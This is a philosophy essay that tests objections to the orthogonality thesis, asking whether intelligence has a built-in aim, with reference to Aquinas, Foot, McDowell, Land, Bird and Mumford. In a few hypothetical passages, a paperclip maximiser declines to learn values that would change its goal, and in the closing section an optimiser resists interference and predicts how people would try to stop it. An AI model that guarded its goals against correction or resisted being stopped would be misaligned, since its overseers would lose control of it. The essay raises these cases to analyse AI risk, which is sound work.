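David Velleman later tried to say what distinguishes this aim, since someone who imagines that it's raining, or assumes it for the sake of argument, also treats it as true in a way. On his view, a believer treats it as true in order to get the matter right, and the aim may belong either to her or to the mechanisms that regulate her beliefs. Ralph Wedgwood explains the aim as a standard, on which a belief is correct if and only if what is believed is true.

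An objector can build on any of these. Planning requires beliefs, beliefs by their nature aim at truth, and so intelligence by its nature aims at truth. There are two things this conclusion could mean:

(i) For every question *q*, if x takes up *q*, x is disposed to arrive at the true answer to *q*.

(ii) x wants, for its own sake, to know the answers to questions.

Facts about belief support at most (i), which a paperclip maximiser would satisfy very well. It would want correct answers about steel, shipping and police behaviour, but it would never investigate whether there was once life on Mars unless the answer affected paperclip production.

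A small calculation shows how (i) and (ii) come apart in practice. Suppose that the maximiser has to choose between a mine that will certainly yield 100 tonnes of ore and a mine that will yield either 180 tonnes or nothing, with equal chances. The risky mine is worth 90 tonnes on average, so without further information the maximiser chooses the safe one. A survey of the risky mine would let it choose correctly in either case, for an average of

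(180 + 100) / 2 = 140 tonnes

so the maximiser should be willing to give up as much as 40 tonnes for the survey. It should give up nothing for a study of the fossils in the rock, if no finding about them could change where it digs. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake would give up at least a little ore to learn about the fossils.

Aquinas draws much the same distinction. He says that the intellect has truth as its object, as sight has colour, but that the will sets the intellect to work. He quotes John of Damascus as saying that it is in our power to learn an art or not. On this view, having an intellect directed toward truth doesn't by itself make someone pursue truth.

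The objector might defend (ii) directly. The Vatican's note quotes Aristotle's remark that "all people by nature desire to know" and describes the desire for truth as part of human nature. The curiosity of young children makes this plausible, but it is a claim about human beings. As with the wish to survive, natural selection may have given us our curiosity because our ancestors did better when they learned about things before they needed the knowledge.

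Curiosity is also selective. Nobody wants to know every truth, down to the number of letters in last year's telephone directories. Boring answers are as true as interesting ones, so something other than truth must determine which ones we want. Bostrom's agent that counts grains of sand seems to satisfy (ii) for a single question. Even if every intelligent agent had to want some knowledge for its own sake, there would still be almost as many possible goals as there are questions.

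A more ambitious argument is that an agent without such a desire would be a worse planner, because no one can tell in advance which knowledge will be useful. An agent that investigated only what seemed relevant would miss useful knowledge it did not expect. This seems right, but it supports investigating widely, which an agent can do for the sake of something else. Companies, for example, have paid for basic research because they expected some of it to make money.

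It isn't clear that (i) excludes even the goal of having false beliefs. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to take holy water and have masses said until belief came. Someone whose beliefs aim at truth can therefore try to acquire a belief for reasons other than its truth, if she does so indirectly. An agent that did this thoroughly enough would stop being intelligent, and Bostrom's exception for agents that want to be stupid already covers that case.

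### The flourishing of a kind

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), found a source of ends closer to biology. We judge living things by the standards of their kind. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is also defective, because wolves live by hunting together. Foot thought we judge the human will in the same way. People need to rely on each other, so someone who breaks her word whenever it suits her is defective as a human being, and Foot counted this as a fault in practical reasoning.

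She relied on Michael Thompson's work on sentences such as "the bobcat gives birth in spring". The sentence is true although many bobcats never give birth, so it can't mean that all or even most bobcats do. Thompson's more extreme example is the mayfly, which breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before breeding. On his view such sentences describe a form of life, and an individual can fail to live up to the form it belongs to.

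An objector could argue from this that intelligence always belongs to a certain kind of creature, such as humans or perhaps crows, and serves the life of that kind, so there is no such thing as intelligence in the abstract. On this view, a man who cared only about paperclips would be using his intelligence badly, however many paperclips he made.

Perhaps he would, but he would still exist, as the lazy wolf does. Thompson's sentences are useful to Foot because they stay true when individuals don't fit them. The account describes how a creature with a given form of life ought to be, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist. To use the account against the thesis, the objector would have to say that an agent with a defective will is not intelligent at all. That takes her back to Aristotle's practical wisdom, which people who are clever but wicked lack.

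The account also makes a thing's ends depend on its kind, so what is good for a wolf differs from what is good for an oak. It is unclear what kind a machine would belong to, since it doesn't grow or breed. If we go by what its makers designed it for, a good paperclip machine is one that makes paperclips.

### The rational wolf

John McDowell raises a deeper problem for this approach in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He asks us to imagine a wolf that acquires reason. It used to hunt with the others because that is what wolves do, but now it can consider other ways of acting and ask why it should do its share. Someone might truthfully tell it that wolves need to hunt together. But the wolf may have noticed that it can doze while the others hunt and still get something to eat, so the fact that wolves need to hunt together no longer settles what this wolf should do.

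This is awkward for the objector, who hoped that intelligence would tie a creature to the ends of its kind. McDowell's wolf can question those ends because it has become intelligent.

She could reply that if reason lets a wolf question hunting, it should also let a maximiser question paperclips, which is roughly Müller and Cannon's point about general intelligence. But answering such a question requires a standard, and if the maximiser consults only its existing goals, it will conclude that paperclips are worth making. McDowell thinks that a decent upbringing gives people a second nature, which lets them see reasons they would otherwise have missed. The wolf could answer its question in this way, but only if it had been given such an upbringing, and McDowell doesn't suggest that skill at planning can take the place of one.

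Alasdair MacIntyre, who also works in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, suggests how a rational creature might settle such questions. Loughran (1994), in *Freedom and Good in the Thomistic Tradition*, starts from the proposal that a person's good is whatever she would choose if she were virtuous and adequately informed. But nobody can try out all the ways of living open to her. Communities can partly make up for this. Parents who know that their daughter would be glad to have grown up honest can use rewards and examples to make honesty attractive to her long before she could work out why. But communities also disagree, and nobody can compare their traditions from a neutral position. MacIntyre answers that someone can learn a rival tradition from the inside, as one might acquire a second first language. People who began in different traditions and learned each other's might come to prefer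 the same one.

A superintelligence would seem well placed to do this, since it could learn every tradition. But Loughran claims only that people may converge, and his claim is about human beings, who have many needs in common. He also lists virtue as a condition separate from information, so his account does not predict what a well-informed agent without virtue would choose.

A machine that maximises paperclips raises a further difficulty. If learning a tradition from the inside means coming to share its values, the machine has a reason not to do it, because it would make fewer paperclips afterwards. If such learning only means being able to predict what people in the tradition will say and do, the machine can learn every tradition and still have the same goal.

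### Its own increase

Nick Land, an English philosopher, proposed a very different end in his 2013 blog post *Against Orthogonality*, arguing that intelligence ultimately aims at more intelligence. He starts from the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects nearly all intelligent agents to share, such as staying in existence and becoming more capable. Unlike most writers on the subject, he denies that any final goal stands above these. He claims that every final value in nature began as a means that outgrew its purpose. Intelligence, in his view, is the means that serves all the others, and an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that spends its efforts on anything else.

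Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, connects the dispute with an older one about the purpose of human life. When the pursuit of wealth displaces every other value, a believer in orthogonality complains that a means has become an end. Someone who agrees with Land sees no mistake, because he rejects the idea that the means was supposed to serve a higher purpose.

If the argument succeeded, this candidate would exclude far more than the other three. Paperclips, human welfare and truth would all be removed from the grid as final goals, at least at the highest level of intelligence, and a single new column would replace them.

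The appeal to competition doesn't get Land that far. Suppose that an agent has N years, that its capacity doubles in every year that it spends on improving itself, and that in the remaining years it makes paperclips at a rate proportional to its capacity. If it spends *s* years on improvement, its total output is proportional to

2^*s* × (N − *s*)

which is greatest when N − *s* = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 years. With a century to work in, a paperclip maximiser should therefore spend about the first 98 and a half years on improving itself and make no paperclips at all. Throughout that time it does exactly what Land's agent would do, so competition gives Land's agent no advantage over it. Steady doubling for a century is a generous assumption, and if growth slowed the maximiser would start on the paperclips earlier. Even so, a rival could gain an advantage only from the time that the maximiser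 spends on something other than growth, and a maximiser that expected such a rival would take this into account.

Competition could at most determine which agents are common, but the thesis is about which agents are possible. An agent with no serious rivals can have any goal without being outcompeted. Like the cases that Miller and his colleagues describe, the argument therefore counts only against the strong version of the thesis, which covers every environment.

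Land's claim about nature may be partly true, but it counts against his conclusion. Friendship may well have spread among our ancestors because allies were useful, yet many people now value their friends for their own sake and turn down promotions to stay near them. If means can become ends in this way, we should expect a great variety of ends, and there is no obvious reason why only self-improvement should survive.

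Land has another argument, which doesn't rely on competition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want the killings that would follow, and Yudkowsky takes this to show that agents generally try to keep their goals. Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land argues that if Gandhi refuses, he must trust something above intelligence to guide him to the right action, and Land thinks this position defeats itself.

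But Gandhi can refuse on the basis of an intelligent calculation. Count the good he would do without the pill as 1, and suppose the pill would make him ten times as effective, with an even chance of changing his values. If the new values would make him useless by his present standards, the expected good from taking the pill is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and he should take it. If they would make him do as much harm as he would have done good with his present values, the expected good is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, and he should refuse. He could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent.

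Land could answer that Gandhi's present standards are the wrong ones to use, and that a more intelligent Gandhi would have a better idea of what is right. That may be true, but it assumes that greater intelligence leads to the truth about what is good, which is the claim that the stronger reading of Aquinas depends on. If Land relies on that claim, he no longer has an independent argument.

### Adding a goal and excluding one

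Suppose that one of these arguments works after all, and that every intelligent agent wants truth for its own sake. Write T*x* for "x wants truth for its own sake" and C*x* for "x wants as many paperclips as possible for their own sake". The objector has then shown that

□∀x(Ix → Tx)

where I is the level of intelligence in question. To exclude paperclips as a goal she needs

□∀x(Ix → ¬Cx)

and this doesn't follow, unless nothing can want both truth and paperclips.

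Aquinas offers a way to close the gap, because he argues that nobody can have several last ends at once. A last end has to satisfy a person's desire so completely that it leaves nothing more to want. *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God* describes his view as allowing that we want many things, provided that one overriding goal organises the rest. So if intelligence made truth an agent's last end, making paperclips could not also be one.

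The difficulty is that a last end can have parts. Aquinas considers philosophers, mentioned by Augustine, who placed the last end in pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature and virtue. He replies that they thought of these four as making up one complete good. Someone could likewise treat truth and paperclips as one complete good. The combination is bizarre, but Aquinas's argument that there can be only one last end doesn't exclude it.

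The same agent can value both truth and paperclips, even if they compete for resources. An objector may point out that steel that goes into paperclips can't go into telescopes, but a father with two children also has to divide his time, and he still loves them both. How an agent divides its resources depends on how much it cares about each goal.

This matters even if the added goal is one that we would welcome. Suppose that intelligence brought some concern for human welfare with it, and that a superintelligent agent cared ten times as much about paperclips. Let *h* and *p* be the resources it devotes to each. If the value it sees in an outcome is

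*h* + 10*p*

it will spend everything on paperclips, because every unit does ten times as much good there by its standards. The concern for people is real and makes no difference. If each further unit counts for less than the one before, so that the value is

√*h* + 10√*p*

the agent will divide its resources in the ratio 1 to 100, and human welfare will get slightly less than 1 per cent. For an agent that controlled the resources of a solar system, that could be more than enough for everyone now alive, though a small change in the formula removes it.

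An objector could avoid these calculations by giving the added goal absolute priority, so that the agent would never trade any of it for any number of paperclips. The desire for paperclips would then affect the agent's behavior only when the added goal was not at stake. If that goal were knowledge, the agent could still be dangerous, since it might take the Earth apart to build a better telescope. Giving absolute priority to concern for human beings would rule out the agents that people worry about. But even a sound argument that intelligence brings concern for people would leave open how strong that concern had to be.

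## Whether intelligence in people and machines is a real power

Most arguments that intelligence has a built-in aim start from human beings. To apply them to machines, the objector needs premise (4), that intelligence is a power in both people and machines. Some philosophers who believe in powers would reject this premise even for people. They accept that mass and charge are powers but see no reason to say the same about macro properties, those of large and complicated things.

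### Real properties and mere predicates

Alexander Bird, who derives laws of nature from fundamental powers, distinguishes real properties, which he calls "ontic", from whatever corresponds to a predicate, because a made-up predicate can apply to things that have nothing in common. His example applies to anything that is the number two, or rises higher than the Eiffel Tower, or consists of fossilised dinosaur bone. He counts as real only the properties that a correct and complete science would mention. Friend and Kimpton-Nye similarly distinguish dispositions, which they call "predicatory" properties, from powers, which are ontic. So a teacher who calls a pupil intelligent may be saying something true about how the pupil tends to behave without naming a real property.

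Bird argued in *Overpowering* (2016) that even if powers give a good account of fundamental properties, they don't help explain topics such as causation, intentionality or free will. Explaining those would require macro powers, and he thought we had no reason to believe in any. The argument from physics for fundamental powers doesn't extend to macro powers, because it assumes that nothing further can be said about what underlies an electron's dispositions. Chemists can say a great deal about what underlies the behaviour of benzene.

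Benzene is aromatic, which means roughly that its atoms form a ring and share some of their electrons around it. Bird allows that all aromatic compounds might necessarily share certain dispositions, but he holds that aromaticity consists in the structure of the molecules rather than in those dispositions, which the structure explains. Kimpton-Nye, in *Debating Powers*, sees a general strategy in this example, which is to take a property that helps explain things in science, discover that its essence lies in structure or composition, and conclude that it isn't a power.

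The recipe might work for intelligence. If neuroscientists discovered that being intelligent is having a brain with a certain organisation, people with that organisation would be good at solving problems, perhaps in every possible world. But on Bird's view the organisation would be the nature of intelligence, and the ability to solve problems would only follow from it. He thinks that theories of agency need only "mere dispositions", which a Humean can also accept.

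### Spheres, soap bubbles and white blood cells

Mumford, in *Where the Real Power Lies* (2021), replies that Bird offers a false choice between accepting only fundamental properties and accepting an absurd abundance of properties. Being spherical isn't a fundamental property, but it has little in common with Bird's invented predicate. Anything spherical is disposed to roll in a straight line down a slope and to leave a round mark in soft sand, and Mumford thinks nothing without these dispositions could be a sphere.

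E. J. Lowe gave Mumford the example of a soap bubble, which is spherical but sticks to the slope. Mumford answers that the bubble is still disposed to roll, but its stickiness masks the disposition by preventing it from rolling. Peter Unger's example is a sphere so soft that it would collapse as soon as someone let go of it. Mumford replies that it loses the disposition only when it stops being a sphere.

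Mumford says something similar about leukopenia, the condition of having too few white blood cells, which is on Bird's list of properties that are not powers. Leukopenia raises the risk of infection, and instruments can detect it. Mumford can't see how leukopenia and epilepsy could have swapped symptoms and effects on instruments while each remained the same condition. He adds that scientists could not use a property to predict anything unless its causal role were fixed, at least in our world.

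Kimpton-Nye thinks that these examples don't count against Bird, who can agree that nothing could be spherical without being disposed to roll. For Bird, a power's essence has to be dispositional, while a sphere's essence is geometrical, since it consists in every point on the surface being the same distance from the centre. Mumford doesn't mind if one can specify a power's essence without mentioning dispositions. He cares that a power has a fixed causal role and produces its manifestations. So Bird and Mumford may agree about spheres but disagree about how to use the word "power".

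The objector's premise (1) requires only that nothing can have the property without its causal profile, so she can use Mumford's sense of "power" rather than Bird's stricter one. But this makes premise (3) harder to defend. A sphere rolls because of its shape, but its shape is not *for* rolling. If intelligence is like that, its nature might be a certain way of handling information, and the objector would have to show that an aim follows from it, as rolling follows from roundness.

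Kimpton-Nye (2022), in *Pandispositionalism and the metaphysics of powers*, would give her an easy way to defend premise (4). Like some other philosophers, he holds that a power has a character of its own that grounds its dispositions, and he argues that on this account every real property is a power. Premise (4) would then need only the claim that intelligence is a real property. But even shapes would be powers, so we would learn very little about whether a property has an end from the fact that it is a power.

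Mumford also replies to critics who insist that the laws of nature could have been different. He says science requires only that a property keep its causal role in worlds that share our laws. An objector to Bostrom's thesis who retreated to this position could show at most that no intelligent agent *under our laws* wants only paperclips. That wouldn't refute the thesis, which is about what is logically possible, but in practice it would matter just as much as a refutation, since nobody can build a machine under other laws.

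### One ability or many

To show that intelligence is a real property, one must say what it is. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler explains "Mary is intelligent" with a series of conditionals. If someone gave Mary a complex mathematical problem, she would solve it easily. If she faced a difficult choice, she would weigh the alternatives sensibly before acting. The series has no obvious end, whereas fragility shows itself in more or less one way. Gilbert Ryle, who wrote about such dispositions in the 1940s, thought that intelligence could show itself in endlessly many ways. *Intelligent Capacities* (2018) defends the view, in Ryle's spirit, that intelligent capacities are a distinctive type of disposition.

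Something can satisfy some of the conditionals without satisfying others. Some good mathematicians make terrible decisions about money, and a pocket calculator does long division without deciding anything. If "intelligent" is short for a list of abilities, the objector can't say what intelligence as such is directed toward. Skill at algebra may have one end and skill at bargaining another, and nothing guarantees that the list as a whole has one. Mumford, who accepts many macro powers, doesn't think that every conjunction of powers is itself a power.

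There is some evidence that intelligence is a single property, at least in people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But this could also happen if abilities helped each other to develop, as reading helps a child with arithmetic problems written out in words. The evidence is also only about human beings, whose brains have much the same plan. Machines have been more uneven, and a program that beats every grandmaster at chess may be unable to do anything else.

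Even if intelligence is a single property, it may, like aromaticity, be the wrong kind of property for the objector's argument. Mumford thinks aromaticity is a determinable, a general property that things can have in various specific ways, as things can be coloured by being scarlet or navy blue. He suggests that the real properties are the specific ones, so it is no surprise if aromatic things do not all share one set of powers.

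Intelligence looks like a determinable too, since it comes in many degrees and varieties. If Mumford is right, the real powers would be specific forms of intelligence, such as a crow's or a physicist's, and premise (3) could be true of some and false of others. An objector who showed that human intelligence is directed toward truth would then not have shown that other forms are.

### What a brain and a chip might share

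A property is multiply realisable if things with different make-ups can have it. Tugby gives the example of thermostats. If a device is disposed to regulate temperature in the right way, we can be pretty sure it is a thermostat, whatever is inside it. If machines can be intelligent at all, intelligence is multiply realisable too.

Bird thinks a property is not a power if its essence lies in its structure. But a brain and a chip have little structure in common, so if both are intelligent in the same sense, the essence of intelligence presumably lies in what it enables them to do. This helps the objector against Bird, but brains and chips may not share a single property. Intelligence could be like jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who discovers something about one can't assume that it holds for the other.

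Philosophers who write about the causes of behaviour have three main options, which Kistler sets out for dispositions such as fragility. Armstrong identifies a disposition with the microscopic property that underlies it, so a glass's fragility is its molecular structure. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson hold that the two are distinct and that only the underlying property causes anything. Kistler argues that a macroscopic disposition can be distinct from the property that underlies it and still be a cause.

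Whether premise (4) holds depends on which of these views is right. If Armstrong is right, a person's intelligence is a property of neurons and a machine's is a property of circuits, so they are two different properties, and we can't learn anything about one from the nature of the other. If Prior and her colleagues are right, the person and the machine can share a disposition, but it doesn't cause anything that either of them does, so it isn't a power in Mumford's sense. The objector therefore needs something like Kistler's view to support premise (4).

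Kistler answers an old objection to the view that intelligence is a real power. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". One might likewise object that "she solved the problem because she is intelligent" explains nothing, since solving problems is what "intelligent" means. Kistler replies that having a disposition doesn't guarantee its usual effect. A fragile vase that falls on a hard floor may not break, because the floor may be on springs or the vase and the floor may contain magnets that repel each other. So it isn't true by definition that a fragile vase breaks when it falls, and its fragility can be among the causes when it does. Similarly, an intelligent person may fail an easy test because she has a fever, so her intelligence can be among the causes when she does solve a problem.

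Others object that dispositions can't be causes because only changes can be causes, and dispositions are standing conditions. Kistler replies that a wire's resistance helps to determine the current in it even though the resistance doesn't change. Both replies seem right, and they make it reasonable to treat intelligence as a cause of what intelligent agents do.

The more kinds of physical system we count as intelligent, the less those systems need to have in common. Two thermostats with different insides share the power to regulate temperature and perhaps little else. A brain and a chip could presumably share only some ability to predict, plan and solve problems, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. Human intelligence may come with curiosity, loneliness and a fear of death, but if we make these part of the nature of intelligence in order to give it an aim, we lose the reason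 for thinking that a chip could have it.

### Evolved powers and artefact powers

Bird later accepted some macro powers. In *Fundamental Powers, Evolved Powers, and Mental Powers* (2018), he remains sceptical about the existing arguments for them but offers a different argument for ones that evolved. Evolution might make a difference because natural selection can favour different structures for the same ability. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately and differ in construction, but natural selection favoured both because they allow animals to see. A description of the tissue would leave out this shared ability.

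If only evolved macro properties are powers, human intelligence probably qualifies as one, since our ancestors' ability to solve problems presumably helped them to survive and have children. A computer has no ancestors in this sense. Premise (4) would then be true of people but false of most machines, and the objection wouldn't apply to the agents that Bostrom is writing about.

According to Tugby, Barbara Vetter replied in the same year that Bird's reasons for accepting evolved powers apply equally to the powers of artefacts. Thermostats show the parallel. Some use a metal strip that bends as it warms and others use an electronic sensor, but both designs are on the market because they regulate temperature. Vetter calls her position explanatory dispositionalism. Tugby, who thinks his view resembles hers, accepts a higher-level property only if it contributes to theory and explanation. For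 example, nobody would learn much about what the human thymus is for from an account of how its electrons and protons move.

On this test, whether a machine's intelligence is a real power is partly an empirical question. We can explain why a chess program wins just by saying that it is good at chess. But if a machine does well at many tasks that its makers never prepared it for, a general ability may explain its record better than a long list of separate skills. This seems to me the best argument for premise (4), though it could succeed for some machines and fail for others.

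The argument from explanation gives little support to premise (3). Suppose a machine that usually plays chess to win is told to lose as quickly as it can without making an illegal move. It will probably lose very quickly, and its skill explains the loss just as well as it explained the wins. A full explanation of either result has to mention what the machine was trying to do as well as how well it could do it. If we believe in a power because explanations need it, we should attribute to it only the nature that those explanations require.

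### Whose aim a missile has

A machine's aims may come from the people who make and use it. A hammer is for driving nails only because people make it and use it for that. If the same is true of a computer, then its aims depend on its maker's wishes and not on the nature of its intelligence.

Tugby disagrees. On his account, a homing missile gets its goal from its own plastic and persistent powers, whatever anyone intends. He cites Rosenblueth and Wiener, who pointed out that a complex weapon might turn out to be disposed to kill people its designers never meant to harm, and might pursue them as flexibly and persistently as it would its intended targets. It seems right to say that such a weapon is after those people, even though nobody wanted it to be.

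A stricter follower of Aristotle would deny that the missile seeks anything. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that animals, plants and the elements have a source of change and rest within them, while a bed or a cloak does not, except insofar as it happens to be made of wood or wool. He reports the sophist Antiphon's argument that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, what grew would be wood and not a bed. On this view, the missile's steel and silicon have natures, and their powers to bend or conduct are real. But the missile as a whole has no nature, and the goal of hitting a target belongs to the people who arranged its parts.

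The dispute matters most when a machine departs from its design. Suppose engineers build a missile to hit warships, but a software mistake makes it reliably steer around every obstacle toward lighthouses. Tugby should say that its goal is to hit lighthouses. The Aristotelian should say that it is a defective device for hitting warships, just as a blunt knife is a defective device for cutting. Tugby's description seems the better guide to what the missile will do next, though the Aristotelian's might be more useful for deciding who is legally liable.

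The Aristotelian has some trouble with machines that nobody designed in detail. A carpenter arranges every joint in a bed, but engineers who train a neural network set up a process that adjusts the connections, and often can't say what the resulting parts do. This makes it harder to attribute the network's organisation to their intentions. She could answer that a gardener who guides a vine over a frame to make an arch doesn't foresee every twist either, and the arch is still an artefact. But the vine has a nature of its own, and if the network does too, she has conceded that its organisation doesn't come only from the engineers' intentions.

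Neither view supports the objection. If the missile has no nature, it has no power of intelligence with an end built into it. If its aims are its own, as Tugby thinks, they depend on how its parts happen to be organised, and those parts could equally have been organised to make it seek lighthouses instead of warships.

### Minds that need powers

Koons and Pruss argue in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?* that functionalism works only if the causal roles that define mental states consist of powers. If they are right, any machine with a mind has real powers, and premise (4) becomes much easier to defend.

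They follow a procedure due to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Start with the complete and true theory of psychology, which nobody has yet. Replace each mental word in it with a variable, and add that there are states that fit the resulting pattern. Anything with states that fit the pattern has a mind. The pattern consists of clauses such as this one:

If x were in internal state S*n* and received input I*m*, x would go into internal state S*k* and produce output O*j*.

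A woman in state S*n* might have a bomb strapped to her that would go off if she received input I*m* in that state. She never receives it, and she obviously has a mind, but the clause is false of her because she would die before she could produce any output. One could add the condition that she survives, but Koons and Pruss then imagine a neuroscientist who has written a script for her thoughts and stands ready to force her back to it if she deviates. She follows the script of her own accord, and he never does anything. Yet whatever state she had been in, she would have ended up in the scripted one, so the clauses are false of her again.

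These are versions of the problem that finks and masks raise for dispositions, and the remedy is similar. The theory should say that being in S*n* gives the woman a power to produce O*j* and S*k* in response to I*m*, instead of saying what she would do. She has that power whether or not someone would interfere with it.

People can also lose the use of their abilities through illness or injury and still have minds. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, is conscious but can move almost nothing. So the theory has to specify what mental states *normally* bring about. Koons and Pruss examine three accounts of what "normally" means here. On the Aristotelian account, what a thing ought to do depends on its nature, so it ought to respond to a condition C with an effect E exactly when its nature includes the power to do so.

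On another account, a thing is supposed to do what its makers or users intend, as with hammers. They reject this account for minds because it would require every mind to be an artefact made by an earlier mind, and so on without end. So a computer couldn't have a mind merely because its makers intended its parts to work as a mind's parts do.

The remaining account uses natural selection to define a part's function as whatever the part did in the animal's ancestors that helped them survive and reproduce. One difficulty is that a mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it. If consciousness depends on functions, that animal's children would be conscious and it would not, even though the mutation worked the same way in all of them.

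Koons and Pruss also imagine a planet exactly like ours, except that every animal about to die vanishes to a distant region and a perfect replica of its corpse appears in its place. Nothing in that region can affect anything outside it. If the animals die there, natural selection operates as it does here. But suppose that aliens in the region rescue every animal and enable it to reproduce forever. Then no animal loses out to another, so there is no selection. On the evolutionary account, the animals still on the planet would have no functions and no minds, and the aliens would have brought this about without being able to affect the planet.

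A defender of the evolutionary account could point out that some properties do depend on distant facts, as a banknote's being genuine depends on who printed it. But it is much harder to accept that being in pain depends on such facts. The argument against the evolutionary account is therefore strong, although the conclusion that only Aristotelian powers will do is less secure. Koons and Pruss admit that they could have left the idea of what is normal unanalysed, and a functionalist who wants to avoid Aristotelian powers might do the same.

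If they are right and some machine has a mind, then that machine has a nature that includes powers. The stricter Aristotelian says that no artefact has such a nature, so either they or the Aristotelian must be wrong, or machines don't have minds. Either way, the powers in question relate states to inputs, outputs and other states. A clause for planning would describe how beliefs and desires normally combine to produce action. It would have to fit people with very different desires, so it couldn't specify anyone's final goals. Even if some clause specified that minds are supposed to want the truth, an account of what is normal allows for minds that don't.

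### Goals from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a machine has goals depends on how it was trained. He compares two methods. In supervised learning, a system learns to give better outputs in response to individual inputs. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, and training takes account of how its outputs affect later inputs. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning can learn to give up a queen now to win later. In Butlin's view, training can give functions to the outputs of both kinds of system, but only reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue goals through their effects on the world.

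His account resembles the evolutionary one, with training in place of natural selection, but it avoids the objection that the evolutionary account absurdly implies the first animal with a working brain had no experiences. On his account, the first time a program happens on a good sacrifice, the move doesn't yet serve a goal, because training hasn't reinforced it. That seems right, since the move was a lucky guess.

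The dependence on history is more of a problem. Suppose two companies train robots to fetch crates. One rewards its robot for fetching green crates, in a warehouse where the green crates are also the heavy ones. The other rewards its robot for fetching heavy crates, in a warehouse where the heavy ones are all green. By coincidence, the two robots end up with exactly the same software. If a robot's goal is whatever its training rewarded, one robot aims at green crates and the other at heavy crates, although they would behave identically in any warehouse. Tugby can avoid this result because, on his account, the robots have the same powers and therefore the same goals. One could find out what those goals are by giving the robots a choice between a light green crate and a heavy red one.

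The history-based view is worse for the objector than Tugby's. If the two robots have different goals but exactly the same abilities, their abilities can't fix their goals. The view also suggests that trainers can produce any goal they can consistently reward. The experiments that trained copies of one model toward opposing characters also suggest this, though a character may not be a final goal.

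### With the power and without it

Either a superintelligent machine would have the power that premise (4) describes or it wouldn't.

Even if a machine lacked intelligence as a real power, perhaps because only evolved things have macro powers or because artefacts have no natures, it could still predict, plan and carry out its plans, including plans to make paperclips. Someone may deny that this is real intelligence, but that wouldn't make the planning any worse. So an argument about the nature of a power that the machine lacks doesn't restrict what it does with the abilities it has.

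The objector could reply that nothing without the power would ever plan that well. An argument of Mumford's might seem to support her. He thinks that without real powers, an intention wouldn't produce the action that follows it, and the agent, if it counts as one, could have no confidence in what it would do next. Such a machine would be a hopeless planner. But Mumford also concedes that the difference between powers and mere dispositions isn't empirical. On the Humean view, the right movements regularly follow decisions, and no observation would reveal the absence of a power producing this regularity. So a lack of real powers wouldn't make a machine observably incompetent, and nobody could rely on it to limit the machine's abilities.

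If the machine does have the power, the objector can move on to premise (3). But the reasons for thinking the machine has it also affect what the power can be like. If we say that a person and a machine share a power because both can solve many kinds of problem, we have described a power to solve problems, and if our reason is that every real property is a power, we have said nothing about ends. The objector might claim instead that the shared power includes an end nobody has noticed yet, but she would have to find this end in both people and machines. Evidence that people want knowledge or happiness wouldn't be enough.

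A dispositional essentialist who denies that intelligence can be paired with any goal would be helped by holding that there are macro powers, that artefacts can have them, that intelligence is a single power however it is realised, and that this power has an end that excludes most goals. These views are consistent with each other, and philosophers defend the first two with respectable arguments. But the arguments that intelligence is a single power mostly appeal to what it does for any goal, which makes it harder to believe that it has an end that excludes most goals.

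### An optimiser without beliefs

Bostrom has a fallback in case the objector succeeds. He suggests that it might be possible to build an "optimization process", his more neutral term, with arbitrarily high intelligence but a makeup so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. If someone could build it to pursue any given final goal, the thesis would still hold even if every being with beliefs and desires had to want the same things.

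Natural selection gives some idea of what such a process could be, since it produced the albatross's wing without believing anything or wanting birds to fly. But it is very slow and can't plan ahead, and Bostrom needs a process that finds good solutions fast and prepares for future events.

The essentialist's best answer is to question whether the alien process lacks beliefs and desires. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes prediction and planning. Whatever predicts must have states that can turn out right or wrong, and whatever plans must favour certain outcomes over others. These states may be spread through the whole system, with no separate component for belief, but human beliefs may be spread through the brain too. If states with these roles are enough for belief and desire, the alien process has both, and an argument that covers all believers covers it as well. If they aren't enough,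 the process doesn't value anything for its own sake, so it has no final goals in the usual sense and isn't an example of the combination that the thesis says is possible.

This answer works against the thesis as worded. It makes the fallback look either unnecessary or irrelevant, and it leaves open the possibility that intelligence, properly speaking, has ends of its own. But the first half of the answer doesn't rule out any goal until the essentialist says what those ends are. The second half only changes what we call the process. Denying that a process has intelligence or goals would not prevent it from reliably turning steel into paperclips, resisting interference and predicting what people would do to stop it.
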